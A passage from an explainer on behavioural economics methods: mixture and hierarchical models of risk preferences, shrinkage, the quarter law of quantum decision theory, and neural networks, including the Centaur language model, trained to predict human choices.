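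A representative can match a group's total choices and still be wrong about what would make the members better off. Kirman reports an example by Michael Jerison in which a representative makes the same choices as two people combined, but prefers situation a to situation b while both of them prefer b. This is possible because the representative's preferences only have to fit the totals, which don't show how much each person gets. A government that relied on the representative would choose a, although both people prefer b.

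## How do mixture and hierarchical models estimate the differences?

Researchers can estimate how preferences vary across a group instead of describing the group with a single number. In a mixture model, the group consists of a few types, each with its own decision rule and share of the group. In a hierarchical model, each person has their own parameters, and a group distribution describes how these vary. Both approaches lie between pooling everyone's choices and fitting a separate model to each person, as Orme and Hey did.

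### The likelihood of one person's choices

Suppose person i has made several choices. For each type k, the type's decision rule and parameters imply a probability for every one of them. If the choices are independent for a given type, the probability of the whole set is the product of these probabilities, f_k(i). The researchers don't know which type the person belongs to, so they weight each product by the type's share of the group, π_k:

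L_i = π_1·f_1(i) + π_2·f_2(i) + … + π_K·f_K(i).

L_i is the likelihood of person i's choices. The likelihood for the whole group is the product of everyone's L_i, and researchers look for the shares and parameters that maximize it.

Take a group in which 30% of people are a steady type, who show an Allais reversal in any one problem with probability 0.1. The other 70% are an Allais type, for whom the probability is 0.6. One person shows two reversals in five problems. Two reversals can fall among five problems in ten ways, so the probability of this result is

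steady type: 10 × 0.1² × 0.9³ = 0.073

Allais type: 10 × 0.6² × 0.4³ = 0.230.

Weighting these by the shares gives 0.3 × 0.073 = 0.022 and 0.7 × 0.230 = 0.161, so the person's likelihood is 0.183. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the person belongs to the steady type is that type's part of the total, 0.022/0.183, or 0.12. The same calculation for every possible result gives:

| Reversals in five problems | Expected share of the group | Probability of belonging to the steady type |
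|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 0.96 |
| 1 | 15% | 0.65 |
| 2 | 18% | 0.12 |
| 3 | 24% | 0.01 |
| 4 or 5 | 24% | Below 0.001 |

In practice, researchers know neither the shares nor the reversal probabilities. They often estimate both with the expectation-maximisation algorithm, which alternates between two steps. Starting from guesses, researchers calculate each person's probability of belonging to each type. They then re-estimate the shares and reversal probabilities, counting each person towards each type in proportion to those probabilities. Suppose they start with equal shares and reversal probabilities of 0.2 and 0.5, and the group's results match the table exactly. After one round, the steady type's share is 39% and the reversal probabilities are 0.20 and 0.61. Further rounds bring the estimates towards 30%, 0.1 and 0.6. The algorithm can get stuck at a solution that is better than those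 close to it but not the best overall, so researchers usually repeat it from many starting points.

Some researchers instead assign each person entirely to the most likely type. *Who is More Bayesian* (2025), a study of how people and ChatGPT update beliefs, likens the two methods to mixed and pure strategies in a game. All-or-nothing assignment is simpler to report, but it can distort the estimated share of each type. In the example, everyone with at most one reversal would count as steady, which would raise the steady share from 30% to 34% and misclassify between 8% and 9% of people.

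### Mixing over people or over single choices

The formula for L_i multiplies a person's choice probabilities first and weights the types afterwards, so each person keeps one type throughout the experiment. Some researchers reverse the order. With two types, and with a_t and b_t as the probabilities of the person's choice in problem t under each type's rule, the two versions are

mixing over people: π·(a_1·a_2·…·a_T) + (1 − π)·(b_1·b_2·…·b_T)

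mixing over single choices: [π·a_1 + (1 − π)·b_1] × … × [π·a_T + (1 − π)·b_T].

The second version works as if each person drew a new type for every choice. Everyone in the example would then have the same reversal probability in every problem, 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.45. This version predicts that only 7% of people would show either no reversals or five out of five, compared with 24% if each person keeps one type. With a single problem per person, both versions predict 45% reversals.

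Harrison and Rutström applied their mixture model to single choices, to allow one person to follow expected utility in some choices and prospect theory in others. Their 158 students in Florida each faced 60 pairs of lotteries, with outcomes presented as gains, as losses from an initial endowment, or as both. From 9,311 choices, they estimated a weight of 55% for expected utility (95% confidence interval 41% to 69%) and 45% for prospect theory. The 55% is the weight of expected utility in a typical choice, not the share of students who followed it.

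Allowing for both theories also changed the estimates for prospect theory. The loss-aversion coefficient was 1.38 when prospect theory alone was fitted to every choice, and 5.78 in the mixture. This difference overstates the increase in loss aversion for amounts above $1, because the exponents of the value function changed too. In the mixture, winning x dollars has a value of x^0.61 and losing them has a value of −5.78·x^0.31, so a loss counts 5.8 times as much as an equal gain at $1 but only 2.9 times as much at $10. With prospect theory alone, a loss counts about 1.4 times as much at either amount.

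### What shares did researchers find?

Bruhin, Fehr-Duda and Epper (2010), in *Risk and Rationality*, used a mixture model to sort people into types in three sets of data, two Swiss and one Chinese, with real gains and losses. In all three, roughly 80% of people distorted probabilities to some degree. The rest treated probabilities almost at face value and behaved essentially like people who maximise the average payout. Nearly everyone belonged to one of the two types with a probability close to 1.

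Conte, Hey and Moffatt (2009), in *Mixture models of choice under risk*, found similar shares among 53 students in York, who made 100 choices on each of five days. They compared expected utility with rank-dependent utility and also let risk aversion and probability weighting vary within each type. With the functions that fitted best, 80% of people belonged to the rank-dependent type, with a confidence interval from 69% to 91%. The mixture fitted far better than either theory alone. But the share depended on the assumed functions:

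| Utility function | Probability weighting | Rank-dependent share |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Can overweight some probabilities and underweight others | 80% |
| Power | Overweights all or underweights all | 59% |
| Exponential | Can overweight some probabilities and underweight others | 75% |
| Exponential | Overweights all or underweights all | 70% |

In their tests, the best-fitting combination did not fit significantly better than the others. The 80% also includes people whose probability weighting was so slight that they nearly maximised expected utility, so Conte and colleagues think the share of strictly rank-dependent people is somewhat lower.

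In a later paper with the same main title, *Risk and Rationality*, Bruhin, Manai and Santos-Pinto (2021) added a third theory, salience theory, which holds that people pay most attention to the outcomes in which the two options differ most. An example is Kahneman and Tversky's choice between a 33% chance of 2,500 and a 34% chance of 2,400. If separate draws determine the two payoffs, the most striking possibility is winning 2,500 when the other option would have paid nothing, which favours the riskier option. If one draw determines both, the most striking possibility is getting nothing when the other option would have paid 2,400, which favours the safer one. With one draw, that possibility remains the most striking when both options gain an extra 66% chance of 2,400, so salience theory predicts no Allais reversal. Prospect theory predicts the same choices whether the payoffs depend on one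 draw or two.

The 283 participants, mostly students in Lausanne, made choices with both kinds of draw. They showed the usual Allais reversals in 28% of possible cases when the draws were separate and in 17% when they were linked. Neither theory alone explains both figures, since prospect theory predicts no difference and salience theory predicts no reversals with linked draws. The mixture model assigned 38% of people to prospect theory, 34% to salience theory and 28% to expected utility. When the researchers admitted only two of the theories, the shares changed:

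| Theories admitted | Expected utility | Prospect theory | Salience theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 28% | 38% | 34% |
| Expected utility and salience theory | 56% | Not admitted | 44% |
| Prospect theory and salience theory | Not admitted | 62% | 38% |

The shares always add up to 100%, so a model that leaves out some people's best theory has to assign those people to the theories it includes. Without prospect theory, the share for expected utility doubles, even though the choices are the same.

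Nearly everyone in this study, too, belonged to one type with a probability close to 1. This doesn't prove that people come in distinct types. If one theory gives each of a person's choices a probability that is typically 2% higher than under the other theory, the advantage multiplies over 500 choices to odds of about 20,000 to 1. The person is assigned to whichever theory in the model fits better, but the two may fit almost equally well, and both may fit badly.

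The expected-utility types made the noisiest choices. In the York experiment, their errors were more than twice as large as those of the rank-dependent type. In Lausanne, expected utility correctly predicted only 64% of its type's choices, while prospect theory predicted 76% and salience theory 83% of theirs. The models may therefore assign some people to the expected-utility type mainly because their choices are too noisy to support a more specific theory.

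### How many types are there?

Researchers often add types one at a time. *Who is More Bayesian* describes stopping when a likelihood-ratio test no longer supports an additional type, or choosing the number of types with the best Akaike score.

If the additional type has a share of zero, its parameters have no effect on the likelihood, so the usual distribution for the test statistic doesn't apply, as Bruhin, Manai and Santos-Pinto point out. This matters more when an additional type improves the fit only slightly. It hardly matters in York, where adding an expected-utility type to the rank-dependent model produced a statistic of 287, when about 13 would have been significant at the 1% level by the usual rule.

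Even a correct test for the number of types doesn't establish how many distinct groups of people there are. If risk aversion follows a smooth but lopsided distribution, a model with two normally distributed types may fit much better than a model with one, even though people don't fall into separate cautious and bold groups. *Who is More Bayesian* explicitly uses its types to approximate an unknown distribution, which doesn't require them to correspond to real groups.

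### Why the lotteries affect the shares

Researchers can check a method by simulating people with known preferences and seeing whether the method recovers those preferences. In *Theory as Data Compression*, Cueva (2026) simulated some people who maximised expected utility and others who valued money in proportion to its amount but distorted probabilities. Each simulated person gave noisy valuations of 50 lotteries, and Cueva recorded how often three criteria identified the right theory.

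Besides the Akaike criterion, which counts parameters, Cueva used cross-validation, which fits each theory to four fifths of a person's answers and checks its predictions for the rest. Cueva's preferred criterion, minimum description length, penalises a theory more heavily if it could have fitted a wider range of answers to these particular lotteries. Suppose that exactly half of a group follow each theory. Cueva's recovery rates then imply that the following shares would appear to maximise expected utility:

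| Lotteries used | Akaike criterion | Cross-validation | Minimum description length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide range of payoffs and probabilities | 50% | 50% | 48% |
| Narrow range of payoffs | 46% | 30% | 53% |
| Narrow range of probabilities | 55% | 75% | 48% |

Cross-validation could classify 30% or 75% of the same group as expected-utility maximisers, depending only on the lotteries used. When the payoffs are close together, changing the curvature of the utility function hardly affects the predictions, so a person's answers provide little information about the curvature and the estimate mostly reflects noise. The wrong theory can then predict the held-out answers better because its parameter is easier to estimate.

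Penalising theories for their number of parameters doesn't solve the problem. In another simulation, both theories had two parameters and the lotteries covered a wide range, but the Akaike criterion correctly classified only 48% of the expected-utility maximisers, compared with over 99% of those who weighted probabilities. The two parameters of the utility function had similar effects. Those of the probability-weighting function could change its height and curvature separately, so it fitted more of the noise.

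Cueva classified the simulated people one at a time. A mixture model should do better because it uses everyone's choices to estimate each type's parameters, but it can't distinguish theories that predict nearly the same choices for the lotteries in the experiment. Cueva also reanalysed the choices of 179 people from the 2010 study and found that most still distorted probabilities under every criterion. Minimum description length mainly favoured simpler models of that distortion over fuller versions of prospect theory.

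### Types or individual estimates?

Bruhin, Manai and Santos-Pinto tested their types on a different task. Participants chose between a safer and a riskier lottery and later stated the value of each separately. People often choose the safer lottery but put a higher value on the riskier one, which salience theory can explain. The rate of these reversals, after subtracting those in the opposite direction, was 43% for the salience type, 33% for the expected-utility type and 26% for the prospect-theory type.

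The researchers predicted the differences between the three types well, though three averages are a small test. But the predictions were about 27 percentage points too low for every type, and they explained only 5% of the differences between individuals. Predictions based on a separate fit for each person explained only 2.5%.

The researchers concluded that most of the variation within types was noise, but they had only about 82 choices per person for the estimates. With so few choices, separate fits for each person can predict badly even if members of the same type really do differ. A hierarchical model can keep some of the information in each person's choices without treating all the variation between people as real.

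### How a hierarchical model adjusts individual estimates

Suppose a group's coefficients of relative risk aversion follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2. One person's 25 choices, analysed separately, give an estimate of 1.3 with a standard error of 0.4. So high a coefficient is rare in this group, and the estimate is imprecise, so the person is probably less cautious than it suggests. If τ² is the variance of people's true coefficients and s² the variance of the estimation error, the best estimate is

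w × (person's own estimate) + (1 − w) × (group mean), where w = τ² / (τ² + s²).

The weight w has the same form as the reliability of a test score. Here it is 0.04/(0.04 + 0.16) = 0.2, so the estimate falls from 1.3 to 0.2 × 1.3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.66. Statisticians call this shrinkage. If the standard error halves whenever the number of choices quadruples, the results are:

| Choices per person | Weight on own estimate | Estimate for this person | Mean squared error, separate fits | Mean squared error, everyone given the group mean | Mean squared error, hierarchical |
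|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.2 | 0.66 | 0.160 | 0.040 | 0.032 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.020 |
| 400 | 0.8 | 1.14 | 0.010 | 0.040 | 0.008 |

The advantage of shrinkage over separate fits is largest when each person makes few choices, while its advantage over using the group mean for everyone is largest when each person makes many. In a real experiment, researchers don't know the group's mean and spread, so they estimate these together with each person's parameters. Balcombe and Fraser (2025), in *Flexible estimation of parametric prospect models using hierarchical bayesian methods*, describe this as borrowing information across people, which is possible because the model assumes that everyone's parameters come from a common distribution.

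Nilsson, Rieskamp and Wagenmakers (2011), in *Hierarchical Bayesian parameter estimation for cumulative prospect theory*, tested the approach on simulated choices. Its estimates were somewhat more accurate and less variable than those from separate fits. But Scheibehenne and Pachur (2014), in *Using Bayesian hierarchical parameter estimation to assess the generalizability of cognitive models*, point out that all the simulated people had the same parameters. This is the most favourable case for shrinkage, because moving an estimate towards the group mean tends to move it towards the truth.

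Scheibehenne and Pachur used real choices instead. In each of two sessions a week apart, 64 people chose one lottery from each of 138 pairs. With hierarchical estimation, people's parameter estimates differed less between the sessions, and the model assigned a higher probability to new choices. But the correlation between the two sessions' estimates did not improve, and neither did another measure of predictive accuracy.

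The smaller differences between sessions are weak evidence, because shrinkage produces them automatically. Suppose someone's estimates in the two sessions are 0.3 and 0.9, the group mean is 0.5, and w is 0.5. The adjusted estimates are then 0.4 and 0.7, so the difference halves. Giving everyone the group mean in both sessions would make the parameters look perfectly stable. Shrinking everyone's estimates by the same proportion leaves the correlation between sessions unchanged. The better prediction of new choices is more convincing, because it doesn't follow from shrinkage alone.

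The benefit of hierarchical estimation doesn't depend on Bayesian methods. In *Hierarchical Maximum Likelihood Parameter Estimation for Cumulative Prospect Theory*, Murphy and ten Brincke (2018) obtained more reliable individual estimates with a hierarchical version of maximum likelihood than with other common methods.

### When shrinkage hides a subgroup

The usual hierarchical model assumes a distribution with a single peak. Suppose instead that 90% of people have a coefficient of 0.4 and 10% have one of 1.4. The group mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.3. If the standard error is again 0.4, w is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.36. Someone in the minority whose choices happen to give their true coefficient, 1.4, gets a hierarchical estimate of 0.82.

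Shrinkage still reduces the mean squared error for the whole group from 0.16 to 0.06, but increases it for the minority from 0.16 to 0.35. A graph of the estimates would have one peak and a long tail, so the researchers might not notice the problem. Scheibehenne and Pachur raise the same concern about real data, where extreme values may be genuine, lasting characteristics of a person.

With enough choices to reduce the standard error to 0.1, w rises to 0.9, the same person's estimate becomes 1.31, and the two groups become visible. With fewer choices, researchers can compare the hierarchical model with a mixture model. If they correctly assumed two types with coefficients of 0.4 and 1.4, the person would have a 0.72 probability of belonging to the cautious type, whose coefficient is 1.4, and their estimate averaged over both types would be 1.12. Researchers can also combine the two approaches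 by letting parameters vary within each type, as Conte and colleagues did.

### Parameters that trade off against one another

More choices don't help much if different combinations of parameters give outcomes nearly the same value. In Tversky and Kahneman's formula, losing x has a value of −2.25·x^0.88. Replacing this with −4.55·x^0.70 doubles the loss-aversion coefficient but changes the value of any loss between 25 and 100 by less than 14%, so a few noisy choices could favour either version. Nilsson and colleagues found that estimating separate exponents for gains and losses can seriously distort the loss-aversion coefficient, so Scheibehenne and Pachur used the same exponent for both.

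Even so, some parameters in their models were strongly correlated, which they think explains why hierarchical estimation did not do better. If several combinations of parameters fit a person's choices about equally well, the choices can't determine each parameter precisely, and the model moves the estimates a long way towards the group. *Diagnosing pervasive issues with parameter estimation* reports that some parameter values in prospect theory are easier to recover than others, and that this depends on the design of the experiment. Simulations with the planned lotteries can reveal such problems before anyone takes part.

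Researchers can also limit the parameters to plausible values, either by fixing some of them or by using a prior, a distribution that expresses what they believe before seeing the data. Balcombe and Fraser prefer priors because strong enough data can still move the estimates away from them, which is impossible with a fixed value. They also found that a conclusion can depend on the assumed shape of the value function. With their least flexible function, people appeared to avoid risk when facing losses, contrary to prospect theory. When they allowed the function to behave differently for small amounts, the fit improved and the estimated exponent for losses fell to one or below, which no longer implied that people avoid risk when facing losses.

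## Can a theory predict a group's frequencies without describing its members?

Mixture and hierarchical models predict a group's choices by estimating what the people in it are like. A researcher who only needs the share of a group that will choose an option could try to predict it directly. In 2008, Vyacheslav Yukalov, a physicist, and Didier Sornette, a researcher at ETH Zurich, proposed a theory that does this.

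Quantum decision theory takes its name from the mathematics of quantum measurement, from which it was derived. Researchers can apply it without knowing any physics, and it doesn't imply that the brain is a quantum object. In *Quantum Decision Theory in Simple Risky Choices*, Favre, Wittwer and colleagues (2016) point out that Newton developed calculus to study the planets, although calculus itself is not about planets. In *Dynamic probabilistic decision networks*, Yukalov and Yukalova (2026) now derive the main formulas without quantum theory and call quantum behaviour in the brain an "unjustified assumption".

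### Utility plus attraction

The theory splits the probability of choosing option A into two parts:

p(A) = f(A) + q(A).

The utility factor, f, is the share of people who would choose A for its usefulness alone. The attraction factor, q, covers everything else, such as feelings, biases and the way researchers present the options. Both p and f add up to 1 over the options, so the q values add up to 0. With two options, the q values are therefore equal in size and opposite in sign.

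For two gambles that can only win money, the usual formula is

f(A) = U(A) / (U(A) + U(B)),

where U is the expected utility or, in most applications, simply the average payout. If A has twice the average payout of B, f(A) is 2/3. Someone who always maximised the average payout would choose A every time, so f already contains a good deal of noise. A fuller version of the formula has a parameter that moves f towards 0 or 1, but the applications of this formula described here set it to zero.

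*Quantitative Predictions in Quantum Decision Theory* (Yukalov and Sornette, 2018) compares p with the fraction of people who choose an option, because it interprets probabilities as long-run frequencies. It also assumes that a group consists, to a first approximation, of similar people who choose probabilistically. But *Quantum decision making by social agents* (Yukalov and Sornette, 2012) allows q to differ between people, and to change over time in the same person, while f is the same for everyone. It describes its theory as one of the "aggregate behavior of a population".

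The comparison works even if people differ. If person i has an attraction factor of q_i, the group's expected frequency is f plus the average of the q_i. The group's frequency can therefore test only that average, not how q varies between people.

Yukalov and Sornette treat one person's repeated choices the same way as a group's choices. This is harder to defend, because one person's frequency depends on that person's own q, which may be far from the group's average.

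### The quarter law

To predict a frequency, researchers need a value for q. Yukalov and Sornette (2013), in *Conditions for Quantum Interference in Cognitive Sciences*, assume that q is equally likely to take any value from −1 to 1. The density must integrate to 1 over an interval of length 2, so it is ½ everywhere. They then integrate over each half of the interval:

q₊ = ∫₀¹ q·½ dq = ¼

q₋ = ∫₋₁⁰ q·½ dq = −¼.

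The quarter law predicts that the more attractive of two options will be chosen with a frequency of f + 0.25, and the other with a frequency of f − 0.25.

Yukalov and Sornette describe 1/4 as the average absolute value of q, but with this density the average absolute value is

∫₋₁¹ |q|·½ dq = ½.

The integral over the positive half is 1/4 because q has a 50% chance of being positive and averages 1/2 when it is.

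They justify 1/4 by noting that q must average zero, so q₊ and q₋ must cancel, and they take q₊ and q₋ as the typical values for an attractive and an unattractive option. In the 2018 paper they simply define the average absolute value as the integral from 0 to 1. Favre and colleagues add that several other distributions of q, including a triangular one, give 1/4. In all of their examples, however, the size of q is distributed symmetrically around 1/2, so its average is 1/2 and the same problem arises.

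*Quantification of emotions in decision making* (Yukalov, 2022) gives a better argument. Since f + q must be between 0 and 1, q must be between −f and 1 − f. The midpoint of the positive part of this range is (1 − f)/2, and the midpoint of the negative part is −f/2. If we know nothing about f, we can use the midpoint of its range, 1/2, which gives 1/4 and −1/4.

Here 1/4 is a typical size for q, but researchers know f when they make a prediction. If f is 0.9, q can't be more than 0.1, and adding 0.25 to f gives a probability of 1.15. The theory therefore replaces any result above 1 with 1 and any result below 0 with 0.

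### Predicting Kahneman and Tversky's frequencies

The quarter law gives only the size of q, so researchers also need a rule for which option is more attractive. In their 2018 paper, Yukalov and Sornette score each option by multiplying each prize by 10 to the power of its probability and adding the results. In the common ratio problem, with prizes in thousands, a sure 3,000 scores 3 × 10¹ = 30 and an 80% chance of 4,000 scores 4 × 10^0.8 = 25.2, so the sure prize is more attractive. Cutting both probabilities to a quarter changes the scores to 5.3 and 6.3, so the larger prize becomes more attractive.

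They also replace 1/4 with (1 + ν)/6, where ν is the share of problems in which the two options have nearly equal utility factors. In the 14 problems they took from Kahneman and Tversky, ν is 9/14 and the formula gives 0.274. The predictions for the common ratio problem are:

| Option | f | q | Predicted share | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 for sure | 0.484 | +0.274 | 76% | 80% |
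| 80% chance of 4,000 | 0.516 | −0.274 | 24% | 20% |
| 25% chance of 3,000 | 0.484 | −0.274 | 21% | 35% |
| 20% chance of 4,000 | 0.516 | +0.274 | 79% | 65% |

The theory predicts the reversal correctly without fitting any parameter to these percentages. Over all 14 problems, the average error was 9 percentage points and the median was 7. Yukalov and Sornette consider this within the statistical accuracy of the experiment. But in four problems the error was between 14 and 21 points, which is more than three standard errors for a group of about 100 people.

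The theory also makes nearly the same prediction for every problem. In all 14, f is between 0.48 and 0.52, so the theory predicts that a little over three quarters of people will choose the more attractive option. The observed size of q averaged 0.275, almost exactly as predicted, but it ranged from 0.06 to 0.44. Kahneman and Tversky also chose these problems to show where expected utility fails, so clear majorities are unsurprising.

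The predictions depend mostly on the rule for attractiveness, which was devised after the results were known. The number 10 in the rule was chosen because we use decimal numbers, and Yukalov replaced it with 30 in 2022. The refined value of q also depends on an arbitrary cut-off. Two utility factors count as nearly equal if they differ by less than 1%, because 1 stays the same when raised to any power. If we express the difference as a fraction instead of a percentage, the same argument gives a cut-off of 1, or 100%. The utility factors in all 14 problems then count as nearly equal, and the predicted size of q rises to 0.33.

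A prediction for the prisoner's dilemma avoids some of these problems. In this game, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. In an experiment that Yukalov and Sornette cite, about 10% of players cooperated when they knew what the other player had done. Yukalov and Sornette use this as f, add 0.25, and predict that 35% will cooperate when players don't know this. The actual figure was 37%. Here f is a measured frequency far from one half, but the result is a single number that was also known in advance.

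*Quantum Operation of Affective Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reports an average attraction factor of 0.27 for a set of Kahneman and Tversky's lotteries and concludes that the law also holds in a larger set. Such averages can agree with the law even if the law predicts individual problems badly.

### A test on 27 people

Favre and colleagues, who include Yukalov and Sornette, tested the law on 27 people who had each made 200 choices between a sure amount and a chance of winning 50 Swiss francs. If the chance of winning is 40% and the sure amount is 10 francs, the average payouts are 20 and 10 francs, so f is 0.67 for the gamble. Because few choices were exactly alike, the researchers grouped those with the same f to two decimal places. They then subtracted f from the observed frequency to get q.

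The law did not fit individuals well. Favre and colleagues show results for four people. One seems to have always taken the option with the higher average payout, and another preferred the sure amount until the gamble was much better. A third switched gradually from the sure amount to the gamble, and many of the fourth person's choices looked random. Only the third person's choices came near the law's prediction.

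For the whole group, the results were closer. When the two average payouts were equal, q for the gamble was −0.29, so only about 21% of choices went to the gamble. Over all values of f, the average size of q was:

| Method | Average size of q | Standard deviation | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool everyone's choices for each value of f | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Average within each person first | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

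Favre and colleagues conclude that the results agree with the law because 0.25 is within one or two standard deviations of both averages. But the standard deviation only measures how much the values vary. The precision of each average is given by its standard error, and 0.25 is about eight standard errors from the first average and four from the second.

They acknowledge that the standard error is too small to explain the gap, and suggest that their sample was biased. The law assumes that researchers have no prior information, whereas these participants had similar ages, backgrounds and cultures. They add that more participants of the same kind would probably not help. This answer makes the law hard to test, because every real group has some characteristics that could explain a failed prediction.

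The individual averages also depend on how the researchers calculated them. If someone always or never took the gamble at some value of f, Favre and colleagues left out those choices, because q could have been more extreme than the frequency shows. If f is 0.5 and a person faces only two such choices, the result counts only when the person splits them evenly, so q is always 0. With three choices, the only remaining frequencies are 1/3 and 2/3, so the size of q is always 0.17, whatever the person's true probability.

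Even an average of exactly 0.25 would not show that feelings influenced the choices. Someone who simply calculates which option has the higher average payout, and always takes it, has a p of 1 when f is above one half and 0 when it is below. The size of q is then the smaller of f and 1 − f. If the problems cover all values of f evenly, these sizes average exactly 0.25.

### A fitted version against prospect theory

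Kovalenko and colleagues, who also include Yukalov and Sornette, gave up the fixed value of 1/4. They used the Berlin data on 142 people and 91 pairs of lotteries, which they had also used to study how often people change their answers. In their model, f is a version of prospect theory in which choices follow the logit rule, and the attraction factor is

q(A) = min(f(A), 1 − f(A)) × tanh(a·[V(A) − V(B)]).

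The function tanh is always between −1 and 1, so p can't go below 0 or above 1. V is a second expected utility, based on an exponential function of the person's wealth, and the parameter a sets how strongly q responds to it. If a is 0, the model reduces to prospect theory, so the researchers could test whether adding attraction improved the fit.

For the group, it did so significantly, even after allowing for the two extra parameters. Kovalenko and colleagues estimated both models from the first session and used them to predict the second:

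| Prediction for the second session | Prospect theory | With attraction |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared errors in the group's frequencies | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Typical error implied by that sum | 9.1 points | 8.1 points |
| Individual choices predicted correctly | 73% | 74% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from lotteries that could lose money. The sum of squared errors fell from 0.26 to 0.13 for pairs with only losses, and from 0.29 to 0.28 for pairs with only gains.

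The exponential function explains this. With the estimated parameter of 0.05, adding 100 units to every outcome divides the difference in V by e^(0.05 × 100), or about 148. The difference in V between a sure loss of 50 and an even chance of losing 100 or nothing is therefore 148 times as large as the difference between a sure gain of 50 and an even chance of gaining 100 or nothing. In this model, attraction is mainly an aversion to large losses. Prospect theory might fit just as well with a value function that treated large losses differently, so the result isn't good evidence for a separate attraction factor. It also doesn't test the quarter law.

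The model also reverses the theory's original 2012 account of how people differ, in which f was the same for everyone and q varied. When Kovalenko and colleagues fitted the model to individuals, they gave each person their own prospect-theory parameters in f but used the same values of q's two parameters for everyone.

Yukalov himself has criticised formulas of this type. He argues that parameters fitted to one set of lotteries may not suit another, and that q disappears when the two utilities are equal, which is often when the choice is hardest and attraction strongest. The second criticism applies fully only if f and q use the same utility. They use different utilities in the model by Kovalenko and colleagues, so q can be large even when f is one half. But q is still very small for gains, so prospect theory has to explain any strong preference between gambles that offer only gains.

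Fitting also gives up an advantage that Yukalov and Sornette had claimed for their theory. In 2013, they objected that most quantum models of thinking fit their parameters to the same observations the models are meant to explain. Kovalenko and colleagues partly avoid this problem by predicting the results of a second session, although it had the same people and lotteries as the first.

The gain of one percentage point for individuals looks small, but Kovalenko and colleagues suggest that choices are too random for anyone to predict much better. Their model's own probabilities implied an expected accuracy of about 75%. As a more independent check, participants changed about 29% of their answers, so predicting that everyone would repeat their first answer would have been right 71% of the time.

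To see how much better a perfect model could do, suppose people's choice probabilities are fixed and they don't remember their answers. If someone makes their more likely choice with probability m, the best possible prediction is right with probability m, and the switching rate is 2m(1 − m). If m is the same for every choice, a switching rate of 29% means m is 82%. If people are instead certain about some choices and toss a coin for the rest, 58% of choices must be coin tosses, and the best possible accuracy is 42% + 29% = 71%. The limit is therefore between 71% and 82%, so a better model could gain at most about eight points on the 74% that Kovalenko and colleagues achieved.

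### Networks trained on choices

With enough data, researchers can also predict frequencies by training a neural network, which learns a formula from examples instead of starting with one. In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (2021), Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues did this with almost 10,000 pairs of gambles. They trained networks to predict the proportion of online participants who chose one of the gambles in each pair, then tested the networks on pairs they had left out of the training.

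Some of the networks had to keep the form of an existing theory. One, for example, could learn any utility function but had to multiply utilities by probabilities. Others had fewer restrictions and, with enough training data, predicted the proportions better than expected utility or prospect theory. The best of these let the value of a gamble depend on the gamble it was paired with.

Peterson and colleagues also built a model that is easier to interpret, which they call a mixture of theories. It has two utility functions and two ways of weighting probabilities, and a network sets how much each one contributes for a given pair of gambles. The model predicted almost as well as the most flexible network. The mixture varies from problem to problem, but unlike mixture models that sort people into types, this model makes the same prediction for everyone facing the same problem.

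A network trained this way can't recover the spread between people. To minimise its squared error, it has to predict the average of the individual probabilities, P, and learning their variance, V, would not reduce that error further. A group in which 70% always choose one option and 30% always choose the other gives the network the same training example as a group in which everyone chooses the first option with probability 0.7.

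The network also learns the noise in participants' choices. In *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* (2024), Thomas, Straub and colleagues found that choices in the online data were closer to an even split than choices in laboratory data, even when one gamble was plainly better. They then trained a network on laboratory choices and added noise to its predictions. The resulting model predicted the online data better than any other model that had not been trained on those data.

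Binz, Akata and colleagues trained Centaur, the language model in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), on individual choices instead. They started with an existing language model and trained it further on written records of 160 psychology experiments, with more than 60,000 participants and 10 million choices. Centaur predicts each choice from the instructions and the same person's earlier choices.

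This can teach a model something about how people differ. Suppose again that P is 0.7 and V is 0.085. Before someone has chosen, the best estimate of their probability of choosing A is 70%. After they have chosen A once, it is

(P² + V) / P = 0.575 / 0.7 = 82%,

and after they have chosen B once, it is (0.7 − 0.575)/0.3, or 42%. If everyone had the same probability, it would stay at 70% in both cases. A model that predicts people well from their past choices has therefore learned how strongly one choice predicts the next, although this can reflect habit or memory as well as lasting differences between people.

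In almost every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of people it had not been trained on better than established psychological models did. The comparison favoured Centaur in one respect. Each psychological model had a single set of parameters for all participants, so it could not adjust to a person's tastes, whereas Centaur could infer them from that person's earlier choices. A hierarchical model with parameters for each person would have been a stricter comparison.

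Binz and colleagues also used Centaur to simulate whole sequences of choices. In a learning task where some people plan ahead and others repeat whatever was just rewarded, the simulated participants included both kinds and mixtures of the two, much like the real ones. These simulations are better evidence about the spread of strategies than accurate predictions are, because Centaur generates them without being given a real person's earlier choices.

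The result may not hold generally. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025), Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues confirmed that Centaur predicts real people's next choices well, but found that the behaviour it generates on its own differs systematically from human behaviour. When Centaur predicts a real participant's choices, each new choice the participant makes corrects its later predictions. In a simulation, its predictions are based only on choices it generated earlier, so small errors can accumulate.
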